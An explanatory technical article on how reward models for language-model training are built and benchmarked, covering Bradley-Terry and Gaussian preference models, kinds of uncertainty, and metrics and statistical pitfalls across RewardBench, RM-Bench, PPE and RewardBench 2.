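# Benchmarking Reward Models: Metrics for Point-Estimate and Distributional Models

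## Reward models and the preference data they learn from

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response to it and outputs a score, which estimates how much people would prefer that response to others. Developers of AI assistants use reward models because they cannot write a formula for what makes an answer good. No program can settle which of two poems is better, for example. People can still say which of two answers they prefer, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that this is far easier than writing a good answer. A reward model learns from a large collection of such comparisons and can then score responses nobody has looked at.

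Most reward models start from a pretrained language model, called the backbone. Developers add a small output layer that converts the backbone's internal representation of the text into a score, then train the resulting model on comparisons.

### Preference pairs and their labels

A preference pair, the unit of data, consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The chosen poem, which opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow", follows this rule throughout, while the rejected poem breaks it in the opening line, "In circles bright, the goldfish glides". To make the pair, one prompts a language model once with the rule and once without it, then attaches the prompt that includes the rule to both poems.

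"Chosen" means only that the response was preferred to the other one. Both responses may be correct or both may be wrong, and a reward model can still learn from the pair.

A few lines of code could assign the label in the goldfish case. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used such programs, called verifier functions, for prompts with checkable constraints, such as an emoji at the end of every sentence. Because a verifier checks only its rule, they also checked by hand that the responses that obeyed the constraint had not become worse in other respects. For factual questions, they had two language models judge each response independently and assigned a label only when the two agreed.

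For most open-ended prompts, the labels come from human annotators or from a language model used in their place. Annotators often answer on a scale, for example from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better". Developers usually keep only which response was preferred, so a strong preference and a slight one produce the same label.

Preference data also loses information when several people's judgments of the same pair are merged into one label. Suppose three of four annotators prefer response A to response B. Most datasets take the majority vote and record a hard label, with A chosen and B rejected, just as they would if all four had preferred A. A soft label instead records the share of votes for A, here 0.75. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual annotations for MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs and four annotators per pair,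 and for HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators each. The earlier public versions held only merged labels, so a model trained on them cannot learn which pairs were close calls. The original HelpSteer2 release also left out the samples with high disagreement.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from labels to scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly all reward models rest on the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that a judge picks A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If one writes each strength as the exponential of a reward r, which may be any number, the formula becomes

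P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. The quantity r(A) − r(B) is the reward margin.

If response A has a reward of 2.0 and response B has a reward of 1.0, their strengths are e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, so the probability that a judge prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. A reward difference of zero gives a probability of 0.50, and a difference of 3 in A's favor gives about 0.95.

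Training adjusts the model so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and the training procedure minimises its average over the dataset. In the example, if the annotators chose A, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If they chose B, it is −log 0.27 = 1.31, and the correction to the margin is also larger, in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the wrong response (0.73 against 0.27). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

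With a hard label, the loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so that pair alone sets no upper limit on the margin. With a soft label of 0.75, the losses for the two possible outcomes are weighted by 0.75 and 0.25, and their sum is smallest when the predicted probability is 0.75, which means a margin of log 3, or about 1.1. Soft labels therefore let a Bradley-Terry model learn from split votes, but Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) observe in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the model can express the split only by shrinking the margin. The margin ends up near zero both for two almost identical answers, between which everyone is indifferent, and for two very different answers that divide the annotators evenly.

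The formula also means that preference data can determine rewards only up to an additive constant, which affects almost every comparison between reward models. Adding 10 to both rewards in the example gives 12.0 and 11.0, but the margin is still 1.0, the probability is still 0.73, and the loss is the same. In general, (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B) for any constant c, so no amount of data can determine c. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the true one, but only up to such a constant. Because each pair compares two responses to the same prompt, the constant may even differ from prompt to prompt.

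Only differences between scores for responses to the same prompt carry information from the training data. A score of 12 from one model is therefore no better than a score of 2 from another, and a threshold such as "accept anything above 5" does not carry over between models.

Doubling the rewards to 4.0 and 2.0, however, raises the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.88, though A stays ahead of B. The doubling therefore changes the result of a metric that checks predicted probabilities, but not of one that checks only the order of the two scores.

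### Two uses of the scores

The simpler use is best-of-N selection. A language model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. The language model does not change. The choice depends only on which response scores highest, not on the gaps between scores, so a single badly overrated response can spoil the result.

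The other use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference data and train a reward model on it, and then train the language model further using the reward model's scores. In this last stage, the language model is called the policy. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers that of the rest. Early work usually used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update. Later alternatives include group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Most implementations also subtract from the reward a KL penalty that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the model it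 started from.

Best-of-N selection and RLHF depend on different properties of the same scores. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the best-of-N winner nor the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. Doubling every reward also leaves the winner unchanged, but in RLHF it has the same effect as halving the weight of the KL penalty, so the policy drifts further from the reference policy. A reward model that ranks responses correctly but gets the scale of the rewards wrong can therefore work well for selection and less well for training.

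### One number or a distribution

A point-estimate reward model outputs one number per response, such as 2.0. A distributional reward model outputs a distribution over possible rewards, such as a normal distribution with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.5. The term here also covers models that output an interval or a set of samples, and ensembles, which are groups of reward models whose scores form the distribution.

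What the extra number adds shows up in a comparison. Let response A have mean 2.0 and response B mean 1.0, as before. If each reward follows its own normal distribution, the probability that A's reward exceeds B's is

Φ( (mean(A) − mean(B)) / √(sd(A)² + sd(B)²) ),

where sd is the standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With standard deviations of 0.5 for both responses, this comes to 0.92. With standard deviations of 2.0 it comes to 0.64. The means, and hence the order of the two responses, are the same in both cases.

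Like the reward, the standard deviation has no absolute scale. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so preference pairs alone are not enough to tell whether a standard deviation of 2.0 is large or small.

The arbitrary constant can make an ensemble look very uncertain even when its members agree about the preference. Suppose one member scores response A 2.0 and the other response 1.0, while a second member scores them 7.0 and 6.0. Both predict that people prefer A with probability 0.73, but the standard deviation of A's score across the two members is 3.5. For this reason, *RewardUQ (2026)*, a framework for comparing reward models that output uncertainty estimates, includes a training penalty that pulls rewards towards zero.

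### Epistemic uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement

Even a spread on a sensible scale can stand for different things.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the training data. Suppose five reward models are trained on a preference dataset that contains no questions about Fortran, an old programming language, and they rank the same two Fortran programs differently. Experienced programmers might agree immediately about which program is better. The models' rankings differ because the training data didn't determine how to compare Fortran programs, and a few hundred labelled Fortran pairs would make their rankings more consistent.

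Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the labels themselves, which collecting more pairs does not remove. Lambert reproduces an example from everyday use in which ChatGPT showed him two responses with nearly the same content to choose between. Such a choice is close to random, and the same person might well choose differently the next day. The best possible prediction for that pair is therefore a probability near 0.5.

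Annotator disagreement is a split in the votes of people who judge the same pair. It is observed directly, whereas epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty explain why a prediction is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues give the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" with a 356-word answer that lists factors to consider and a 53-word answer that leaves the choice to personal preference. Some people prefer the long answer and others the short one, and each may be quite certain. For a reward model with no information about who is asking, this split is indistinguishable from aleatoric uncertainty, because more pairs will not remove the split, though information about the individual user might. Other splits arise from mistakes, such as when one annotator notices a factual error and another misses it. Zhang and colleagues found that individual taste accounts for most disagreements in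 their two datasets, and error for a smaller share.

Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry assumption, as *RewardUQ* explains, each response has one fixed true reward, and all the randomness is in the final choice, which works like a weighted coin toss. Any spread a model reports around a reward must then be epistemic. Other developers assume that the reward itself follows a normal distribution, and the spread their models learn is aleatoric. The same standard deviation can therefore represent different kinds of uncertainty in two models, and a test of one kind may not be a fair test of a model built to express the other.

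### What most benchmarks leave out

Most benchmarks for reward models test none of this. They take one score per response and check whether the chosen response has the highest. In most of *RewardBench 2*, for instance, an item counts as correct when the chosen response outscores three rejected ones. One part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It also considers the size of the score margins, but still uses a single score per response.

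Such a test can score a distributional model only after its distribution is reduced to a single number. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) draws many reward samples for each response and averages them, because benchmarks, best-of-N selection and standard RLHF all use a single score. The two normal models above, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2.0, both average 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B. They therefore receive the same mark, although the first predicts that A wins 92 comparisons in 100 and the second predicts 64.

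## Accuracy and the benchmarks that measure it

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model gives the chosen response a higher score than the rejected one. If a model's margins (chosen score minus rejected score) on five pairs are 2.1, 0.3, 0.01, −0.2 and −4.0, its accuracy is 60%, because three of the five are positive. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the margin, so 0.01 counts the same as 2.1, and −0.2 the same as −4.0. Random scores would give 50% on average.

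Best-of-4 accuracy uses items with one chosen and three rejected responses. An item counts as correct only if the chosen response outscores all three, which is stricter than a single pairwise comparison, and random scores give 25%. A model that ranks the chosen response above any given rejected one 90% of the time has a best-of-4 accuracy between 70% and 90%, because it loses at least one of the three comparisons in 10% to 30% of items. If the comparisons were independent, its accuracy would be 0.9³, or 73%, but all three involve the same chosen response, so a model that underrates it tends to lose several at once.

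Both metrics depend only on the order of scores within a prompt, so they can be used to compare models that score on different scales. Accuracy far below chance is also informative. Malik and colleagues trained some reward models on flipped labels as a control, and one scored 6.1% on *RewardBench 2*, where chance is near 25%.

### Where the labels come from

What an accuracy of 80% means depends on how the benchmark's developers decided which response was the chosen one.

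Some developers label responses by checking whether a math answer matches the known solution or a program passes its tests. Accuracy is then how often the reward model ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, and a perfect model would reach 100% if the labels had no mistakes. These labels leave out most of what people care about in a poem or a piece of advice, and they cannot be used to rank two correct answers.

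Other benchmarks use a language model to judge which response is better. Accuracy on these benchmarks measures agreement with that language model, including its biases. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. A reward model trained on GPT-4's judgments can score higher on a benchmark labelled by GPT-4 just by sharing that preference.

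Human votes come closest to what a reward model is supposed to predict, but their noise limits the accuracy any model can reach.

### The ceiling when labels are single votes

Let p be the share of people who would prefer response A to response B, and suppose the benchmark's label for the pair is the vote of one person drawn at random. A reward model with fixed scores has to favour one of the two responses. It matches the label with probability p if it favours A and 1 − p if it favours B. Its highest possible expected accuracy on this pair is therefore max(p, 1 − p), and its highest possible expected accuracy on the benchmark is the average of max(p, 1 − p) over all pairs.

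If three pairs have p equal to 0.95, 0.75 and 0.50, a model that predicts all three shares exactly has an expected accuracy of (0.95 + 0.75 + 0.50) / 3, or 73%. Predicting the even split on the third pair doesn't improve its score, because accuracy still requires it to choose one response.

Noisy labels also shrink the measured differences between models. Suppose p, the probability that a label favours the more popular response, is 0.75 for every pair. A model that picks the more popular response on 90% of pairs then has an expected accuracy of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70%. A model that does so on 80% of pairs scores 65%, so a ten-point difference between the models becomes a five-point difference in accuracy. Labelling each pair by the majority of several votes raises the maximum expected accuracy, in this example from 75% with one voter to 84% with three.

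One vote per pair is not enough to compute the ceiling, because p is unknown, but agreement between annotators gives bounds on it. Two random voters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If a is the average of this quantity over all pairs, the ceiling lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. It reaches the upper bound when every pair is equally contentious and the lower bound when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang et al.) cites agreement of about 63% for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. If those judgments behave like independent votes from one population, the ceiling for single-vote labels from that population is between 63% and 75.5%, so an accuracy of 72% on such data could be close to the best possible.

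### RewardBench and its saturation

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released *RewardBench*, the first widely used benchmark, in 2024. It has 2,985 prompts in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Each prompt comes with one chosen and one rejected response. According to Ai2's announcement, a reward model wins an item if it gives the chosen response the higher reward. The benchmark's designers looked for pairs with a subtle but checkable difference, such as a bug in one of two programs.

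Wang and colleagues point out in the HelpSteer3 paper that the chosen responses in the math items put the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A model could get these items right by looking for the box, without following the mathematics. For some Chat Hard prompts, the preference labels came from GPT-4, and this favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

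The same paper calls RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the strongest models, partly because the best had passed 95%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, later reached 97.8% with an 8-billion-parameter model. They also compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and seven newer tests. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the newer tests variously rose, fell or stayed the same. Sixteen of the top twenty models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the large number of high scores was weaker evidence of progress than it seemed.

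Contamination is a separate problem because a reward model trained on a benchmark's items can score well without having learned anything general. When a benchmark reuses prompts from well-known evaluations, agreement between its scores and theirs is also hard to interpret. Malik and colleagues saw a possible sign of overfitting to RewardBench. Scores on its two versions correlated less strongly for outside models than for models they had trained themselves without tuning the settings for the benchmark.

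### RM-Bench, JudgeBench and RMB

RM-Bench (2024) covers similar categories but controls for style. It pairs a correct response written by GPT-4o with a version that contains an inserted error, sometimes just a single changed word. People checked that the first version was right and the second wrong. Each version comes in three styles: concise, long, and long with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points.

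An item is easy if the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted, hard if the wrong response is, and normal if neither has the advantage. A model that scored responses only on style would get 100% of easy items right, 50% of normal ones and 0% of hard ones, for an average of 50%. Some real models partly favor style. Liu and colleagues report that an earlier reward model built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scores 88.9% on easy items and 42.1% on hard ones, which is below chance.

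The HelpSteer3 experiments show the effect for individual styles. A reward model trained on English data ranked the concise correct response above the concise wrong one 84.6% of the time. When the wrong response was long, the rate dropped to 59.8%. For a model trained on multilingual data, the rate dropped only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

The best model in the original RM-Bench paper scored 70.1% overall, which left plenty of room for improvement. Liu and colleagues' best model later reached 96.0%, with 93.5% on hard items, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of how to remove biases from reward models, reproduces that result at the top of its comparison. RM-Bench can still reveal a stylistic bias in a new model, but it no longer distinguishes well between the strongest ones.

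JudgeBench consists of pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect, to questions on general knowledge, logical reasoning, mathematics and coding. Many of the questions come from difficult sources such as LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Working out the problem before judging helps on this benchmark. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its high setting, scored 86.2%, against 83.4% for their best reward model.

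RMB takes its prompts from real conversations with chatbots and tests helpfulness and harmlessness, using both pairs and best-of-N items. A language model labels which responses are better. Liu and colleagues' best model averages 86.4% on the best-of-N items, compared with 66.1% for GPT-4o. These figures measure agreement with the language model's labels, so they aren't directly comparable with accuracies on JudgeBench.

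### PPE: human votes and 32 responses per prompt

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with separate parts for human votes and verified correctness.

The human part contains 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The pairs have one vote each, from 6,120 people, in more than 121 languages. For pairwise accuracy, Frick and colleagues leave out the pairs that the voter called a tie. Leaving out ties removes some of the closest calls and so probably raises the ceiling on accuracy, but the remaining labels are still single votes. The benchmark also includes the Brier score, a measure of predicted probabilities, and checks whether a reward model ranks the 20 language models in the same order as the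 voters.

Liu and colleagues report 79.8% on this part for their best model, compared with about 64% for the best earlier open models. If the model did not see these votes in training, it could exceed the average of max(p, 1 − p) only by luck, which accounts for well under a percentage point with this many pairs. That average must then be close to 80% or higher. Collecting a few more votes on a sample of the pairs would show how much room for improvement is left.

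The correctness part draws on five evaluations with automatic checks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (programming) and IFEval (instruction following). For each of 2,555 prompts, one language model wrote 32 responses, and a program marked each response right or wrong. Frick and colleagues mostly dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. The wrong answers are a model's own mistakes, which Frick and colleagues prefer to planted errors, since planted errors may differ from those that reward models have to score in use. Malik and colleagues later found some support for this view. In their factuality data, reward models had more trouble with natural errors than with errors that a model had been told to make.

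With 32 responses per prompt, one can draw a best-of-K curve, where K is the N in best-of-N. For each K from 1 to 32, one repeatedly samples K of the responses and records how often the one the reward model scores highest is correct. At K = 1 there is only one response to pick, so the curve starts at the language model's own success rate. A second curve shows how often the sample contains at least one correct response, which is the highest success rate any reward model could reach.

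Suppose 8 of the 32 responses to a prompt are correct. A reward model scores one wrong response highest, then the 8 correct ones, then the other 23 wrong ones. It correctly orders 184 of the 8 × 24 = 192 pairs of one correct and one wrong response, so its pairwise accuracy is 96%. Its best-of-K accuracy rises from 25% at K = 1 to 71% at K = 7. As K grows further, more of the samples include the overrated response, and accuracy falls to 50% at K = 16 and zero at K = 32.

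PPE summarizes each curve by its highest point, its value at K = 32, and its average squared error relative to the best possible pick. The difference between the first two is how much a model loses by choosing from too many responses.

PPE also reports the AUROC, the probability that a random correct response gets a higher score than a random wrong one. For the single prompt above, it equals the pairwise accuracy of 96%. Since the arbitrary constant in the rewards may differ between prompts, Frick and colleagues first rescale each prompt's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. As a result, the top response to every prompt gets a 1, even if the reward model originally gave it a low score.

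Finally, they draw five correct–wrong pairs from each prompt so that language models that cannot easily compare 32 responses can also be evaluated. The best reward model in their original comparison averaged 69% on these pairs. The NaiveVerbosityModel baseline averaged 46% overall and 31% on the programming problems.

### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues designed *RewardBench 2* to be harder than its predecessor and less exposed to contamination. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions people had asked chatbots. The team checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common evaluations and manually cut an initial set of about 3,000 to 1,865. Five of the six domains use best-of-4 items.

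- **Factuality** (475 prompts) tests whether the model notices false statements, often deep inside a long answer. Requiring two language models to agree on the labels removed about 30% of the items.
- **Precise Instruction Following** (160) adds a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u". All four responses to a prompt come from the same language model. Otherwise, a strong model's answer that broke the rule might really have been better than a weak model's answer that obeyed it.
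- **Math** (183) has one correct and three incorrect solutions. In one item, the angles of a triangle are 27°, 73° and 80°, and the three wrong responses all call it obtuse. Because automatic graders make mistakes on free-form answers, Malik and colleagues checked every item by hand.
- **Safety** (450) tests whether the model prefers an appropriate refusal to compliance with a harmful request. They left out categories where people disagree about what an assistant should do.
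- **Focus** (495) pairs an answer to the question with three that miss it. For a prompt about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the rejected responses discuss its effects on diplomacy, the environment and public opinion. A language model rewrote each prompt slightly to produce them, and Malik and colleagues checked the method but not every item.
- **Ties** (102) holds the rainbow question and others with several right answers, and has its own scoring rule.

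The responses come from 20 language models and some human writers. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, so a benchmark with responses from a single source would give some reward models an advantage.

The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one item in Precise Instruction Following has about three times the weight of one in Focus.

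### How the Ties score works

In a Ties item, the reward model scores every listed answer, right and wrong, and two conditions matter.

1. Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one.
2. The gap between the correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones.

One can define the gap as the lowest correct score minus the highest incorrect score, and the spread as the highest correct score minus the lowest. Suppose a model gives red 5.0, green 4.6 and blue 4.2, and its highest score for a wrong answer is 1.0. Every correct answer scores above every wrong one, and the gap of 3.2 is larger than the spread of 0.8, so the model meets both conditions. A second model gives the same colours 5.0, 3.0 and 2.0, and its highest score for a wrong answer is 0.0. It meets the first condition but fails the second, because the gap of 2.0 is smaller than the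 spread of 3.0. In reinforcement learning, this model would reward a policy more for switching from "blue" to "red" than for switching from a wrong answer to "blue". The domain score is a weighted combination of the results on the two conditions.

The second condition compares one margin with another, so adding a constant to all the scores or doubling them has no effect, but other changes of scale can change the result. If the second model passes its scores through the logistic function, they become 0.993, 0.953, 0.881 and 0.500. The order stays the same, but the gap is now 0.38 and the spread 0.11, so the model meets both conditions. A reward model whose output has an upper limit may therefore do better on Ties than one with unlimited scores, even if the two rank every answer identically. Anyone who converts a reward distribution into a single number has to check whether the conversion produces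 a bounded score.

### Judges that give the same rating twice

Many of the systems on these benchmarks are generative judges, which are language models prompted to evaluate responses in words. Malik and colleagues tested each one in two ways. In the first, the judge receives all four responses and selects the best. In the second, it receives one response at a time and rates it from 1 to 10, and the ratings serve as rewards.

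Ties are common because there are only ten possible ratings. If the correct response shares the top rating with one other response, the judge gets half a point. It gets a third of a point if two others share the top rating, and a quarter if all three do. This equals the judge's average score if it broke the tie at random. A judge that rates every response 7 therefore scores 0.25, which is the chance level.

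Other rules would distort the comparison. The original RewardBench rule requires the chosen response to get the higher score, so a tie gets no credit and a judge that always gave equal ratings would score 0%. The same judge would score 100% under a rule that accepted "at least as high". The choice of rule barely affects accuracy for models with finely graded scores, but it can change a coarse rater's accuracy by many points.

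For each judge, Malik and colleagues report the higher of its scores from the two settings. This gives every judge a fair chance at a suitable prompt format. It also gives judges a small advantage over ordinary reward models, which are scored only once, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to slightly overstate accuracy.

### Current scores and how far one can compare them

The highest *RewardBench 2* average that Malik and colleagues list is 84.1, for an 8-billion-parameter model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Liu and colleagues report 86.5 for an experimental version with more training data. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) reports 85.0 for a generative judge that consults scoring guides and runs checks as needed, and 86.0 when the judge also gets extra material for individual items, such as reference answers. The 86.0 comes from a different test, since ordinary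 reward models see only the prompt and the responses.

The 86.5 average combines scores of 99.2 on Focus, 97.3 on Safety, 87.9 on Factuality, 83.9 on Ties, 83.1 on Math and 67.8 on Precise Instruction Following. The model gets only about 4 of the 495 Focus items wrong, so that domain can hardly distinguish it from a better model. Most of the remaining room for improvement is in the smaller domains.

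Papers do not always average the same domains. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) omits Ties because the domain does not fit its set-up, leaving 1,763 of the 1,865 items. Omitting Ties can reverse a ranking. In Liu and colleagues' tables, a 70-billion-parameter judge called LMUnit averages 80.5 and their 8-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3 averages 78.2. Without Ties, LMUnit averages 78.5 and their model 79.3.

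RM-Bench has a similar problem because papers average its scores in different ways. For the same 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia, the HelpSteer3 paper reports 70.7, averaged over four subject areas, while Liu and colleagues report 72.2, averaged over the three difficulty levels. The two papers' scores at each difficulty level are almost the same.

Even when the averages match, a model that ranks high on one benchmark may not rank high on another. Malik and colleagues compared scores on several benchmarks for 17 of their own reward models. Scores on *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.96 with scores on RM-Bench and 0.89 with PPE's human votes. However, three of the 17 were the models with flipped labels, which widened the range by scoring very low on every benchmark. Without those three, the correlations calculated from the published scores fall to 0.78 and 0.46. Among reasonably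 good models, the ability to recognise correct answers is a rather weak predictor of agreement with human votes.

Reward model rankings can also change with subject matter. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of responses to legal tasks in Chinese. The Skywork model that scores 84.1 on *RewardBench 2* got 70.9% on this benchmark, while the Qwen3-based Skywork model, which scores about six points lower on *RewardBench 2*, got 78.1%. Claude Opus 4.7, a general language model acting as judge, came first with 86.9%.

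In a blind check of about 67 pairs, 5% of the total, two human annotators agreed 84% of the time, excluding ties. The top model's higher score does not mean that it judges better than people. The final labels are cleaner than single votes, because Huang and colleagues kept only pairs where a human check confirmed the automatic scoring. The 84% figure could also easily be off by eight or nine points because the sample was so small.

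Other benchmarks cover formats that the general ones lack. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) tests reward models on sequences that mix text and images. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests instruction following and scores how well a model ranks several responses by Kendall correlation, which is the share of response pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the Skywork model that scored 84.1 gets a correlation of 0.13, which corresponds to about 57% of pairs in the right order. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong et al., 2026) uses long research reports, grouped into 160 pairs, 138 triplets and 33 quadruplets. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate on the pairs, at 91.9%, but picked the best report in only 60.1% of the triplets.

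### Sampling error

With only 33 quadruplets, each item is worth three percentage points. Any benchmark is a sample of the prompts its designers could have chosen, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. If a model answers a share a of n independent items correctly, the standard error of that share is

√( a(1 − a) / n ),

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. For 160 items at 40%, roughly the position of many models on Precise Instruction Following, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 160), or 3.9 points. The interval is 40% ± 7.6 points.

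The standard error of the six-domain average is the square root of the sum of the six squared standard errors, divided by six. The table shows this calculation for a 70-billion-parameter reward model that Malik and colleagues trained. The calculation treats the Ties score as a simple proportion, which is an approximation.

| Domain | Items | Score (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
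| Factuality | 475 | 81.3 | 1.8 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 41.9 | 3.9 |
| Math | 183 | 69.9 | 3.4 |
| Safety | 450 | 88.4 | 1.5 |
| Focus | 495 | 86.5 | 1.5 |
| Ties | 102 | 88.3 | 3.2 |
| Average | 1,865 | 76.1 | 1.1 |

The 95% interval for the average is about ±2.2 points. The three smallest domains hold 445 of the 1,865 items but account for about 82% of the variance, so adding Focus items would barely narrow the interval, while removing items from the small domains would widen it. *Beyond Rubrics* sets aside 100 items per domain to develop its method, which leaves 60 for testing Precise Instruction Following and gives an interval of ±12 points at 40% accuracy. It averages three runs of each judge, which reduces the randomness in the judge's answers but not the error from having few prompts.

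The formula also assumes that items are independent. PPE draws five correctness pairs from each prompt, and RM-Bench uses the same two responses in several combinations of styles. A model that misinterprets a prompt will probably misrank several of its pairs. Treating those pairs as independent makes the interval too narrow, so the error should be calculated over prompts.

### Comparing two models item by item

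The top two standard results on *RewardBench 2*, 86.5 and 85.0, each have a standard error of about one point. Because both models answered the same items, they can be compared more precisely than if they had answered separate sets. With separate sets, the 1.5-point difference would have a standard error of about 1.4, too large to tell which model was better.

Suppose model A gets 400 of 500 items right and model B 385, a difference of three points. Treated as separate samples, the two scores give a standard error of 2.6 points for the difference, so it could well be chance. Items that both models get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. Only the items on which they differ matter. If b is the number that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right, the difference is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is

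√( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n.

If A alone is right on 25 items and B alone on 10, the standard error of the three-point difference is 1.2 points, and two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. If A alone is right on 75 items and B alone on 60, the accuracies are still 80% and 77%, but the standard error is 2.3 points, and equally good models would differ this much more than 20% of the time. This comparison, called McNemar's test, requires each model's result on every item, which cannot be recovered from the two published percentages. For the *RewardBench 2* average, one would calculate the difference and its standard error within each domain and then combine them as in the table.

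Item-by-item comparison is especially useful for two reward models with the same backbone and training data but different output layers, because such models usually make many of the same mistakes. It can show that one trained model beats another on this kind of item, but not that one training method beats another, since the result also depends on the training run. Malik and colleagues trained one backbone on one dataset with three learning rates and one to three passes through the data, and the averages on *RewardBench 2* ranged from 49.8 to 63.5. Even two runs listed with the same backbone, data, learning rate and number of passes scored 60.0 and 59.1. A claim that a new kind of reward model is one or two points more accurate therefore needs several training runs of each kind, with equal tuning effort for each.

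## What distributional reward models output

A distributional reward model usually has the same backbone as a point-estimate model but a different output layer and training loss. The loss largely determines which kind of uncertainty the spread of its predicted distribution represents.

Even the ordinary Bradley-Terry model contains a distribution. Suppose a judge values each response at its reward plus random noise, and picks the one with the higher value. If the noise follows a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.28), the probability of picking A is exactly σ(r(A) − r(B)). A point-estimate model therefore gives every response the same spread, while distributional models let the spread vary between responses.

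### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell introduced an early method of this kind for language models, Distributional Preference Learning, in 2023. They started from hidden context, which is anything that affects a preference but is missing from the data, such as who the annotator was. According to Wang and colleagues, they found that Bradley-Terry training on such data amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others, regardless of how much anyone gains or loses.

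Suppose two thirds of annotators value response A at 1 and response B at 0, while the other third value A at 0 and B at 5. B has the higher average value, at 1.67 compared with 0.67 for A. But two thirds of annotators prefer A, so a Bradley-Terry model gives A the higher reward, by log 2, or about 0.7. Distributional Preference Learning trains on the same pairs but outputs a distribution of reward values for each response, so that a wide spread can signal hidden context.

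### Gaussian rewards

The most common distributional model is the Gaussian one, which outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. In the version that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone (1927), the response with the higher random draw wins, which gives the probability used earlier:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ(z), where z = (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²).

When A is the chosen response, the training loss on a pair is −log Φ(z). If the pair has a soft label c, the share of annotators who preferred A, the loss is −c log Φ(z) − (1 − c) log(1 − Φ(z)).

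Other developers keep the Bradley-Terry coin toss and add Gaussian noise to the rewards that go into it. The predicted probability is then the average of σ(D) over all values of the noisy margin D. This average has no exact formula, so Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use an approximation from the physicist David MacKay:

P(A preferred to B) ≈ σ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(1 + (π/8)(s(A)² + s(B)²)) ).

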